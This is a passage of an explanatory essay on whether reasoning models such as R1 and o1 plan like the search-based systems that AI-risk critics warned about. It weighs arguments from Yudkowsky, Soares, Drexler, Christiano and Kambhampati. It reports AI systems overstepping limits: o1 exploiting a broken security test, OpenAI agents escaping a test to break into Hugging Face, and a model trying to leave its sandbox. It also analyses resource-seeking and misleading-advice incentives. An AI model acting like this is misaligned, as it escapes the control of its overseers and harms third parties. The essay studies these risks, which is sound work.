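Silver and colleagues also tested the trained network alone, by having it play the move with the highest P. It reached 3,055 on the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. The full program, which used the search and had five seconds per move, reached 5,185. If the scale holds over so wide a gap, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program.

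The search therefore made the program much stronger, but the network alone was already strong. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 ran a tree search on 176 graphics processors and was rated 3,144 in the same tournament. The later network came within 90 points of that rating without any search.

Ruoss and colleagues tried to take this as far as possible in chess. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to predict these estimates. To play, their program uses the network to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate, without exploring what might follow.

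The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess. It found the whole winning sequence in 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6 per cent for AlphaZero using tree search. The network can't have memorized most of the solutions, because only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions appeared in its training data.

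The program was weaker against other programs, with a rating of 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons, including occasional tactical mistakes that a computer exploits more reliably than a person does. When several moves all led to a certain win, the network rated them about equally, so the program could switch from one winning plan to another without completing either, and it sometimes drew games it had been winning. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose when the top five moves all looked more than 99 per cent certain to win, which means the program did not play entirely without search. The flaw suggests that search had helped programs follow through on a plan as well as find good moves.

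Training can therefore compress a search into a network that does not visibly search. This supports Yudkowsky's reply about the cat, that behaviour can be directed at a result even if no search happens at that moment. It also makes inspection from outside less useful, because the network may have learned good judgements or may be running its own search between input and output. Researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside networks that play chess and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

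The comparison with reasoning models is limited, though. The chess transformer learned from a program that had already searched and could score every move, so *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm. R1-Zero had no such program to learn from. If its training compressed any search, it was the much cruder process of sampling 16 answers and favouring the correct ones.

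### Why these programs seemed safe

AlphaGo Zero does what the critics meant by outcome-directed planning, and does it better than any person. Nobody had reason to fear it, though, because its model and its goal cover only the board. The rules determine the legal moves, the position that follows each one and the winner at the end. The only possible actions are placing a stone and passing, and every game ends within 722 moves. The model doesn't include the computer the program runs on or the people who could switch it off, so the search can't produce a plan that involves them. Nor can it plan to acquire more computers, as Bostrom worried a search might.

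Game-playing programs remained limited to their games even when more of the system was learned rather than programmed by hand. MuZero learns its model, but only from the games it plays. AlphaZero uses one algorithm for three games but trains a separate network for each, so its chess network contains no knowledge of Go. Ruoss and colleagues call chess a closed domain with limited impact on the real world.

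Planning, however strong, is therefore not dangerous by itself. For the critics' argument to hold, the system must also have a model of the world beyond its task and a goal that acting there would advance.

### Tree search and chain of thought compared

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers MuZero in a part on planning and learned models, and reasoning models in another part, alongside training from human feedback. That arrangement is reasonable for a textbook, but most features of a tree search have at least a rough counterpart in a chain of thought.

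The biggest difference is in the world model. AlphaGo Zero has the rules of Go in a separate component that is always right. A reasoning model working without tools relies on what its network has learned about what follows from what, which can be wrong. One false lemma can ruin a long proof, whereas a Go program never loses because its search included an illegal move. But the network has learned from texts about people, companies and computers as well as mathematics, so its knowledge extends far beyond a board game. The reason for not fearing Go programs therefore doesn't automatically apply to reasoning models.

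A game program has a complete list of candidates, which are the legal moves. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to P at the current position so that the search may try any of them. In a chain of thought, the candidates are whatever approaches the model writes down, such as the turn to number fields in the unit-distance text. The model doesn't have to consider a second approach, and nobody can list the ones it missed.

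A tree search evaluates options with numbers that its selection rule uses directly, whereas a reasoning model evaluates its ideas by writing more text in its chain of thought. For example, it may substitute a result back into the equation or write that an idea looks promising. This text influences what the model writes next, but no fixed rule makes it continue with the approach it rated highest.

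*DeepSeek-R1* gives a clear example of backtracking. A partly trained version of R1-Zero had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice and worked on the resulting fourth-degree equation, then broke off with "Wait, wait" and returned to the original equation. A tree search can return to an earlier position exactly as it was, but the model's failed attempt stays in the text, where it can affect every later token. That might help the model avoid repeating a mistake, or it might keep the model working on a wrong approach.

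DeepSeek reports that the finished R1 does sometimes get trapped in this way. On the 2024 AIME, its single answers were right 79.8 per cent of the time, but at least one of 64 answers was right on 90.0 per cent of problems (its pass@64). Starting again therefore found solutions that backtracking within one chain had missed. Taking the most common of the 64 answers raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. The same method raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. DeepSeek argues that GPT-4o gained little because separate answers can't build on one another as the steps of a chain can. This is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways.

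The last feature is adjustable depth. AlphaGo Zero's operators decide how many rounds of search it runs. R1 mostly sets its own depth, using fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1, under 7,000 for the simpler problems in a set of competition mathematics, and over 18,000 for the hardest. Developers can also limit the number of tokens. When DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 late in R1-Zero's training, both the length and the accuracy of its answers jumped. This limit is close to the setting that Yudkowsky noticed was missing from GPT-3, although DeepSeek changed it during training rather than on a finished model.

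### Attempts to put the tree back

DeepSeek also tried explicit search, following AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Its researchers prompted a model to divide its reasoning into marked steps and ran a Monte Carlo tree search over them. A second network, the value model, estimated how promising each partial solution was. The researchers planned to train both networks on the answers the search found and then repeat the process, as AlphaGo Zero does.

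The search did not work well at scale, for two reasons. First, the number of possible continuations grows far faster for a text than for a chess game. DeepSeek limited how many the search could try at each point, but the model could then get stuck on a solution that was better than similar ones but not the best. Second, DeepSeek found it very hard to train the value model, which guides every step of the search, to judge unfinished reasoning accurately. AlphaGo's success had depended on a value network that kept improving.

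*DeepSeek-R1* reports that tree search can improve a finished model's answers to reasoning problems when a good value model is already available, but that using the search to keep improving the model itself is difficult. Others have succeeded where the steps are better defined, as DeepMind did with AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in a formal language.

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use a search tree in training for ordinary written mathematics. The program has the model propose several next steps at a time and continues until some lines reach an answer or the maximum depth. A verifier then checks the answers. If one is correct, the program raises the scores of the steps that led to it. If none is, the program lowers the score of the wrong line in which the model was most confident. It then compares all the unfinished lines in the tree and continues from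 the most promising one. The method avoids DeepSeek's trouble with the value model because the scores come from checked answers rather than a network's estimates of partial ones. Since the search takes a lot of computation, the program runs it only on problems that the model usually fails.

Wu and colleagues started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already had 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning and scored an average of 61.70 per cent on six mathematics tests. Fifty more steps with the tree search took 330 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and raised the score to 62.95. Ordinary training reached 61.78 in about the same GPU time and only 62.02 after 1,883 GPU hours. The simplest version of the tree search lowered the score to 60.27, and Wu and colleagues needed several refinements to produce a gain. A gain of 1.25 points in a very small model is modest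 evidence that the strongest reasoning models would benefit from tree search.

*DeepSearch* uses tree search only during training, and a user could not tell from the finished model's answers that it was trained this way.

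## The case that reasoning models are the planners the critics described

A chain of thought contains no search tree, but the critics of tool AI never said that planning needed one. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that reinforcement learning on hard problems is now producing the kind of system they warned about. They set out this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in short supplementary essays online. In one of these, *Resources for Chapter 3*, they use "wanting" as Soares did in 2023, to describe only behaviour.

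Their case, parts of which other writers share, has four steps:

1. Language models became good at hard problems only when developers trained them on outcomes.
2. Training on outcomes strengthens whatever leads to the outcome, including persistence and the setting of intermediate goals.
3. The trained model therefore tries an approach, judges how it is going and changes course if necessary.
4. It does better when it has more computation for this, as a planner would.

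They conclude that the model chooses steps by their outcomes and will treat other obstacles as it treats a failed lemma. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to AI risk from Soares's institute, MIRI, draws the same conclusion.

### What training on outcomes selects

The evidence for the first step is a large jump in test scores. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o solved 9.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each, compared with 44.6 per cent for an early version of o1 and 74.4 per cent for o1. R1-Zero provides clearer evidence because DeepSeek measured the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Training doesn't account for all of that model's ability, though, since it could already solve about one problem in six beforehand.

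The post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written three months after o1 came out, gives a simple version of the second step. It argues that a model trained only to predict human text is under little pressure to surpass people, and that even its long chains of thought are series of small predictions in readable language. Once developers reward the final result, models are "explicitly trained to plan ahead". The written reasoning also becomes less trustworthy, because the reward depends on the result and not on whether the text describes what the network computed.

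On this account, long reasoning is harmless in a model that has only learned to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this, and in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* they argue that a model able to predict a physicist's new answer must be able to do the physics. They think it would probably need internal parts that steer its attention to what matters, so training on prediction alone would eventually produce steering. If so, giving up reinforcement learning would only delay the problem.

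Yudkowsky explained the third step in Twitter posts from September 2024, collected as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He regards the habits o1 learned in training, such as noticing errors and backing up, as parts of "going hard" at a problem. His example is a security test in which o1 had to break into a program on another computer and retrieve a secret string. The program had failed to start because of a fault in the test. o1 scanned the network, found an unprotected control interface on the machine running the test, and tried to find out why the program had failed. It then started a new copy with a command that printed the string.

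Yudkowsky compares o1's persistence to that of Stockfish, which contests every pawn without passion because it searches generally for ways to win. He claims that no equally simple program could play chess as well without also contesting every pawn. Likewise, he thinks no equally simple version of o1 would solve hard problems by trying again but give up when a server was broken.

The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, because a system can be very good at reaching an outcome and still do poorly at anything the outcome doesn't depend on. AlphaGo Zero's reward depends on who wins and not on the margin, so extra points add nothing once a win is certain. The chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained sometimes drew games from winning positions. The security test is better evidence, since o1 got past an obstacle that nobody had planned. But breaking into computers was the task, so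 we can infer little from the incident about what o1 would do when the task didn't call for it.

In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize that OpenAI had trained o1 on general puzzles, not on hacking. They infer that driven behaviour "comes automatically". That inference is harder to test on the models of 2026, because developers now deliberately train for persistence. *Who Taught the Models to Do That?* (Breunig, 2026) quotes a job advertisement in which OpenAI calls the models behind its agents "persistent, proactive intelligence". *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) reports that in May OpenAI was training a model to keep trying at things that seem impossible, such as disproving decades-old conjectures.

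If a company trains a model to be persistent and succeeds, that supports Yudkowsky's commercial argument that companies will keep trying to build more driven models because an easygoing one isn't the most profitable. It doesn't show that persistence comes with problem-solving in general. How much drive a problem needs is less certain. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a simple drug might cure Alzheimer's disease, but they think curing cancer is more likely to need a system that goes far beyond today's scientists, and they are most confident that curing ageing would need one.

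Other writers renewed the argument in July 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, the essayist Scott Alexander recalls a common objection, that language models have no goals and merely imitate, so a model imitating a nice character will be nice. He answers with an argument from *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop, that training on tasks adds goals based on success. The AI would want to complete its current task, to do the kinds of things that had succeeded before, and to gain abilities that help it succeed in general.

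In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks better safeguards won't be enough, because the fault lies in the training and nobody knows how to fix it. He also points out that the model that disproved the unit-distance conjecture kept trying to get out of the closed environments OpenAI ran it in. Both writers are trying to explain real misbehaviour, but an agent that breaks into a company to pass its current test needs only the first of Alexander's three goals, and that goal could end with the test.

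### Thinking time as a dial

In 2021 Yudkowsky expected the dangerous system to have a setting like MuZero's search depth, which GPT-3 lacked. o1 had one. OpenAI published two graphs of its accuracy on the AIME with one answer per problem, one against the computation spent on training and the other against test-time compute. Accuracy rose smoothly in both. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so the relation over the middle of the range is roughly:

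accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Suppose that a is 30 per cent, b is 20 points and compute is measured in multiples of some starting amount. Ten times the starting amount gives 50 per cent, and 100 times gives 70 per cent. Each additional 20 points takes ten times as much compute as the last, and the line has to flatten before it reaches 100 per cent.

According to *o1 a technical primer*, o1 does this without any explicit search algorithm. Reinforcement learning made it better at searching implicitly in its chain of thought, so its operators can get better decisions by using more computation. If this is right, o1 has Yudkowsky's dial without the outer program that he thought a mathematician built on GPT-3 would need.

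However, "test-time scaling" can mean generating longer chains of reasoning or sampling more answers, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes both. OpenAI's figures for o1 include gains from sampling. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the AIME score from 74 to 83 per cent, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93 per cent.

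A version of o1 with further training in programming also attempted the six problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. It could submit 50 programs per problem. It earned 213 points when a selection procedure chose the 50 using test cases and a learned score. Choosing them at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it earned 362, above the gold medal threshold.

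In these cases the search takes place outside the model. Sampling would help even a model that never reconsidered anything, as long as its answers varied and some were right. Only a gain from lengthening a single chain is evidence that the model itself searches. *Reinforcement learning agency and taste* suggests that such gains arise because the model has learned intuitions about what is promising, which act as an internal evaluator, and improves on them by exploring. Exploration works well if it amplifies the evaluator's judgement faster than errors accumulate. If so, performance that rises with the length of the chain would mean that the model can tell its good lines of thought from its bad ones.

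But longer writing can also help without any search. People multiplying larger numbers by hand write more lines, but they don't compare alternatives. So we can't tell from a graph of accuracy against computation whether a model is searching or only working through more steps.

The o1 graphs are also two years old. A better guide to the models of 2026 is how long they reason about open problems, as in Huang's trials with GPT-5.5 Pro. The length of the reasoning shows how much thinking the model did, but not how much worse it would have done with less.

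### Search by training and search by the trained model

The argument is weakest between its second and third steps. Training searches over outcomes, but the trained model may not do so when somebody uses it. Yudkowsky and Soares draw this distinction themselves in a note to *The Road to Wanting*. They point out that the engineers who built Deep Blue wanted fame and promotion, but the program searched through chess moves and did not want its engineers to become famous.

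An invented example shows how training could produce a useful habit without a planner. Suppose a model checks its result in 20 per cent of its attempts at a problem. It is right in 60 per cent of the attempts with a check and 40 per cent of those without. Its overall success rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44, and the standard deviation of the rewards is the square root of 0.44 × 0.56, or 0.496. Under DeepSeek's training formula, the average advantages over many attempts are:

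with a check: (0.60 − 0.44) / 0.496 = +0.32

without a check: (0.40 − 0.44) / 0.496 = −0.08

Training therefore makes checking more common, and could do the same for persistence, without the model having to predict what either will achieve. The claim that models are "explicitly trained to plan ahead" leaves out this possibility, since training rewards correct answers however the model reaches them.

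Yudkowsky and Soares reply that habits are too limited for learning new tasks efficiently. A driver who memorizes turns learns new journeys much more slowly than one who learns the street map and works out routes. In a town with 50 destinations, the first driver needs 2,450 lists of turns to get from each one to every other, while the second needs one map and a way of searching it. Training on enough different problems should therefore favour systems that model the world, search through plans and judge outcomes. They argue that planning can develop gradually, because even a little of it is useful.

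Chess-playing networks show signs of look-ahead that nobody programmed in, which gives the reply some support. But strong play alone doesn't show whether a network has learned to search.

Ruthenis, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, expects training to favour the other method, because he thinks deep learning acquires the shallowest abilities that fit its data. These abilities are not literally lookup tables but are as close to them as possible. Consistent with this, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports that o1 made far fewer mistakes when the intermediate steps of a task resembled chains of thought that were common in its training. The argument is weaker when applied to the models of 2026, because a model that disproves an open conjecture can't be following a memorized solution from start to finish, though it may still be combining familiar steps by habit.

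Even flexible behaviour can be hard to interpret. *The Road to Wanting* recounts an old observation of a digger wasp, which drags a cricket to her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and takes the cricket inside. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He reported that he could repeat this 40 times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the inspection after two or three repetitions. She seems to have understood the problem, but Yudkowsky and Soares admit that she may only have followed a higher-level rule about skipping steps. When a reasoning model writes "wait" and tries another method, it is similarly hard to tell whether it has understood the problem or is only following a higher-level rule.

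Several kinds of evidence would help:

- Researchers could change what counts as success while keeping the problem otherwise the same. A model that chooses steps by their outcomes should change its method at once, while a model running on habits should tend to continue as before.
- They could extend Nainani and colleagues' test for look-ahead from single words to whole steps of reasoning.
- They could train one model on ordinary puzzles with no special encouragement to persist, and compare how it handles unexpected obstacles with a model that has only learned to predict text. This would test whether drive comes automatically.
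- They could vary the thinking time and count how often the model works around a restriction. If thinking time is the dial that Yudkowsky feared, the count should rise with it.

Finding a search inside the model would not show what goal the search serves. A reader commenting on Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* suggests, as Ngo does, that a system may be good at working out consequences without wanting any of them. Yudkowsky responds to such doubts by arguing that a goal covering everything the system knows about is simpler than one with extra machinery to limit it in space, time and effort, so training that doesn't control which goals emerge would probably produce at least one goal without limits. He offers this as a sketch of a technical argument and doesn't measure which kind of goal a network learns more easily. Training in separate episodes,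 each with its own score, may favour limited goals.

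## The case that they are problem solvers whose goals end with the task

Another reading is compatible with most of what Yudkowsky and Soares say about search. On this view, a reasoning model tries approaches, judges them and persists, and it may well choose steps by their outcomes, but all its goals lie within the task. For the unit-distance proof, the goal came from the text of a question. If OpenAI trained the model on verifiable rewards, as DeepSeek did, the score depended on the answer and on nothing that happened afterwards. The computation stopped when the model finished writing, so nothing was left running that could promote or defend the result. Mathematicians then decided whether to check, simplify and publish it.

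Proving a theorem does involve goals of a kind. To prove C, a model may first try to prove a lemma B, which would follow from some fact A about number fields. If A turns out to be false, the model looks for another way to prove B. But these subgoals are statements, reached through other statements, and none of them requires a computer, a bank account or a person to be in any particular state. Bostrom's worry about a search that acquires more computers applies only if the search includes that option. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a reasoning model has information about computers, so only its training and the limits on its use could keep that option out.

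### Services and forklifts

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, developed a version of this view before language models became popular. He proposed thinking in terms of "services", systems that each perform some task, including developing new systems. Agents would be one kind of product among many. He objected that writers on superintelligence kept imagining a mind with aims of its own instead. He gave translation as an example of a service that could safely exceed human ability. Broader knowledge of the world improves a translation system, but its task is still to turn one text into another. Developers can therefore limit what a system works on without limiting its knowledge.

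Drexler also argued that a system trained by reinforcement learning need not seek reward or be an agent, and that strong optimization for a narrow task can constrain the system. But he accepted that systems trained this way could be dangerous, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed more study. He expected broad ability to come from combining specialized parts, whereas in 2026 one reasoning model proves theorems, writes software and gives advice. To apply his argument to such a model, we have to treat each use of it as a separate service, and hope that what the model learned for one use doesn't interfere with another.

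The computer scientist Boaz Barak compared this kind of general ability to a forklift in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak can't, but with a forklift he is stronger than she is. Strength can therefore belong to a combination of driver and machine, and he argued that intelligence can too. By his estimate, 99.9 per cent of the computation behind a model like GPT-3.5 went into learning to predict text from a fixed collection. A small amount of fine-tuning and prompting then made it a chatbot or a trading agent. He thought a model could never be trained for trillions of steps by acting and waiting for rewards, so most of the training would still be prediction.

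The estimate predates reasoning models, and R1-Zero's gains from reinforcement learning are large for a thin layer to have produced. The share of computation is also a poor guide to where a system's goals come from, because a small part of a system can direct the rest.

Barak would accept that last point. When a reader objected that such a model is easy to turn into an agent, and that competition will push people to do it, he replied that he had never denied it. In his forklift analogy, the driver can be another AI. He expected many agents with competing aims, all drawing on similar models, rather than one dominant agent. He added that this might not be any safer.

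### Whose goal is it?

In his replies to Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that agents built on language models already return to their target when something gets in the way, but denied that this is the kind of wanting that makes AI dangerous. Suppose a system is good at saying which action would produce the most X, and somebody asks it which action would produce the most Y. If its proposals still favour X, the system has a want of its own. If they switch to serving Y, the goal came from the question, and the user can change it by changing the prompt. The arguments for danger depend on people being unable to control or test what the system wants. Christiano thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it moved between these two meanings of "wanting".

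A participant whose view was closer to Soares's answered that a goal people can see and control is still a goal. On this account, the argument has two stages: long tasks require wanting, and the wanting may not stay controllable. That division is fair, but the first stage alone doesn't support the warning at the end of Soares's post, where people who try to shut the system down become obstacles to it.

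Christiano thought that a system that gets high reward in many different situations is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably accompanied reward in training, and that this becomes more likely as models become more competent. He denied only that the ability to do long tasks causes such wants. Another participant, who was defending the language model agents of 2023, warned that his reassurance would no longer hold if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of the agents' power came from it. Developers have since done a lot of it. The replies to Soares still show that success at long tasks doesn't prove a system has goals of its own, but they can't be used unchanged to defend reasoning models.

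Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, gave a defence that takes reinforcement learning into account. Speaking for himself in a June 2026 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, he conceded that developers might easily train models to deceive by accident. But he expected training episodes to last a week or a month at most, so by default he expected a model to take any opportunity to get a high score by the end of that period. A plan to take over the world would require a much longer-term goal. Shah said that no argument rules out short-term habits generalizing to long-term goals, and he didn't treat the good behaviour of current models as much evidence about far more capable ones.

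### What exactly is bounded?

The claim that a model's goals "end with the task" can mean that its training objective is bounded, that people use it in a bounded way, or that its reasoning stays within bounds. All three are easy to believe when a model without tools answers a mathematics question. When a model has tools and works on long tasks, any one of them can be false while the others are true.

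The *training objective* is bounded if nothing that happens after an episode can change that episode's score. A problem with a reference answer is bounded more tightly, because the right answer was fixed before the episode began and nothing the model does can change it. Other objectives can reward a model for influencing the world. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that even an oracle that aims only to minimize its future prediction errors has an implicit incentive to make the future easier to predict and to get its users to ask easier questions.

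A time limit doesn't remove the reasons for gathering resources either. Suppose that an agent has a task needing W days of computing, and that it could first spend two days breaking into other machines, which would then make it three times as fast. Breaking in saves time if

2 + W/3 < W

which is true whenever W is more than three days. On a one-day task the agent would lose time by breaking in. On a 30-day task it would finish in 12 days. Its goal ends with the task in both cases. Shah's argument is therefore a better reason not to expect a patient plan for world domination than not to expect a burglary in the second week.

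The *use* is bounded if the people running the model only let it produce an answer. They can change this in an afternoon without altering the network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a reasoning model that can call tools, run tests and revise its plan "becomes a sequential decision-maker". *From AGI to ASI* says that superhuman performance may not strictly require an agent, but expects the most influential systems to be fully autonomous because human supervision is costly. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its long-running models may act on their own for hours, days or even weeks. The length of these runs doesn't tell us how long the training episodes are. If a company trains a model on episodes of a few hours and then runs it for three weeks using notes the model writes to itself, the objective was bounded, but training never tested what the model does in the third week.

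The *reasoning* is bounded if the model considers only steps that belong to the task. This is the hardest of the three to establish, and *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue between two researchers, is almost entirely about it. One of them describes an AI that can carry out a six-month research project in machine learning. It sets objectives, tests ideas and revises its plans, and it knows how one could hack into a server for more graphics processors. It never does so, because hacking isn't among the methods it has learned to plan with. It carries out research projects rather than looking for any means of making them succeed.

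The other researcher doubts that such a limit would survive. Research constantly requires people to notice that they lack something, find out where to get it, and use it. An AI able to produce new results must have learned this pattern well enough to apply it to obstacles nobody has met before. He claims that he could find more than ten parts of any genuinely new six-month project that are further from the AI's training than the steps for getting the processors. The first researcher can't refute this but isn't convinced, and his opponent admits that he can't yet properly define "further". It is plausible that such an AI would be able to get the processors, but whether it would tend to do so depends on what training rewarded or punished along the way.

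Even without tools, a model could also reason through larger hypothetical cases and reach conclusions about its aims in situations that its training never covered. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* compares this to a person who is asked for five dollars and wonders what to do the next time, and the hundred times after that. The model might still do nothing more than give the user one answer.

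Even if every conversation starts with a fresh goal, a critic can still expect each new copy to work out for itself that resources and freedom from interruption would help with whatever it has to do. Defenders reply that users who can set a goal in a prompt can also set limits there, for instance that the model must never do anything its makers would forbid if they fully understood it. Better models should understand such an instruction better. But understanding an instruction is a different ability from giving it priority over the task, and a reward that checks only the final answer trains neither.

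Observers disagree about which description fits current models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of their misbehaviour to a jumble of motivations that did well in training and are aimed at apparent success on the task, rather than to coherent misaligned goals. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* goes further and describes leftover habits that don't robustly seek anything. A reply to it calls that description empirically wrong.

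### The plan or the planner

Critics also have an argument that applies even if the model has no goals of its own. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that a plan for a dangerous result is dangerous no matter who carries it out. Soares has since added that for hard enough tasks there may be no finished plan to inspect. Ten successive experiments with three possible results each can turn out in 59,049 (3¹⁰) ways, and a complete plan would need instructions for all of them. Even a chess program can't list its moves before the game. An oracle asked for such a plan would have to fail, recommend running a reasoning system on the spot, or ask for each new observation and return the next step, which its users might not understand. Soares concludes that people would then depend on a system that steers events, and that calling it an oracle would reassure them without changing that.

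This doesn't apply to mathematics, where a model can deliver the whole proof at once because nothing unexpected happens between lines. For work in the world, one answer to Soares is that people can ask for one step at a time and judge each one. In an example from the discussion of his post, an AI works towards a six-month objective while a human rates each hour of its work by how useful it seems. That training would be more likely to produce an AI that does what raters approve of than one that has the six-month outcome as its goal. The AI might also be less effective, since raters can't always recognize a good step. The usual training of reasoning models scores the result instead of the steps.

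A planner is also preferable to an agent because people can strike out a step in a written plan, compare the plan with a rival or throw it away without meeting resistance. An agent pursuing an outcome finds another route when somebody blocks its first. Drexler builds on this in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, pointing out that institutions already manage ambitious projects through delegation, accountability and review, without controlling what their members think. He would divide the work in the same way, so that the systems that draft plans don't choose among them or carry them out.

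The advantage disappears if the planner chooses its words for their effect on the people reviewing them. *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes a remedy, which an invented case makes clearer. A system advises patients on two treatments. A would bring 10 units of benefit and B would bring 8, but when the system describes both honestly, 40 per cent of patients accept A and 90 per cent accept B. A misleading description would raise acceptance of A to 95 per cent. If the score is the average benefit that patients actually receive, it comes to:

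A, described honestly: 0.40 × 10 = 4.0

B, described honestly: 0.90 × 8 = 7.2

A, described misleadingly: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

Training on this score favours the misleading description. If the system is instead scored on how much the treatment benefits a patient who takes it, A earns 10 however the system describes it, and misleading people gains nothing. Drexler concludes that good advice need not be designed to win acceptance, though he concedes that competition may favour systems with perversely appealing messages. Developers put some of that pressure on reasoning models whenever they add a reward for answers that people like, as DeepSeek did late in R1's training.

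Review also depends on how well the reviewers can judge what they read, which was Yudkowsky's worry about the DNA sequence. Someone who leaves an agent to work for a week may see only the request and the result.

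## The case that they do not plan

Both readings so far are compatible with a reasoning model choosing its steps by their outcomes. According to a third reading, reasoning models don't do this, or at least nobody has shown that they do. Its most persistent defenders are the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University, who have tested language models on planning problems since 2022. Below, "the sceptics" means this group and others who doubt that language models plan, and "the critics" means the critics of tool AI. If the sceptics are right, reasoning models are not the kind of system the critics warned about.

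### What the words before the answer do

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to calling a chain of thought "reasoning". They prefer "intermediate tokens", meaning whatever a model writes before its solution. They accept that writing these tokens improves the solutions, but doubt that the question and the tokens together lead to the solution by any logic a reader could follow, beyond making some continuations more probable. They argue that when R1 writes "aha", it only adds a word to the text it is continuing, whereas a person who says it may have just had a change in their mental state.

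R1 writes pages of text about even small problems, and it is unclear how anyone would check whether that text is sound. The group therefore trained its own transformers on mazes, where a program can check the output. Each training example contained a maze, the record of an A* search through it, and the path the search found. Given a new maze, a trained model wrote both a search record and a path. Valid records were only loosely correlated with correct paths, especially on mazes unlike those in training.

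The researchers next trained models on mazes paired with search records from different mazes. If the models had been finding paths by writing out a search, this should have made them fail. Instead they did as well as before or better, and accuracy dipped only when the training set mixed matching and swapped records. Further training with GRPO, DeepSeek's method, made the paths more accurate, but the models trained on swapped records still wrote hardly any valid search records.

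Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that intermediate tokens work like a helpful addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some text A such that

P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

and training teaches the model to write such an A for itself. A needn't mean anything to people. Nor does its length have to reflect how hard the problem is. A model trained on complicated mazes failed on trivial ones with no walls between start and goal, and it often wrote extremely long search records for them, in many cases until it ran out of room.

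These experiments show that intermediate tokens can be useful without being valid reasoning, but they are weaker evidence about R1 or GPT-5.5 Pro. The maze models learned to imitate the records they were given, including nonsensical ones, whereas R1-Zero's habits became common because they appeared in attempts that reached the right answer. Even so, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding outcomes is not enough to make the written reasoning matter to the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues say only that the tokens need not have a meaning people can interpret. They also exempt calls to tools, which have to be in a form the tool can use and commit the model to something in the outside world.

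Even if a model's written reasoning isn't a plan, the model might still plan inside the network and write something else. That would worry critics of tool AI more than a written plan would, because nobody could read the hidden plan.

### Stacking blocks under strange names

The sceptics' more direct evidence comes from problems that need a plan. The best-known set is PlanBench, which the Arizona group developed in 2022. In its main test, Blocksworld, a model has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same problems but renames the actions and relations. In an example that Kambhampati and colleagues reproduce, the goal is for object c to "crave" object a, and R1's output includes the plan "feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, overcome c from a". This means taking block d off c, putting d on the table, picking up c and stacking it on a.

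The disguise does not affect a conventional planning program, which uses only the rules. But it removes cues that would be familiar to a model trained on many descriptions of block stacking, so a large drop in the model's score suggests that it was relying on those cues.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview within about a week of its release. They used 600 block-stacking problems, each with three to five blocks and a solution of 2 to 16 steps. The best earlier model, Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6 per cent of the ordinary problems, and no earlier model had reached 5 per cent on the versions with disguised names. o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. When the researchers replaced the names with newly generated random strings, which the model can't have seen,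 it still solved 37.3 per cent.

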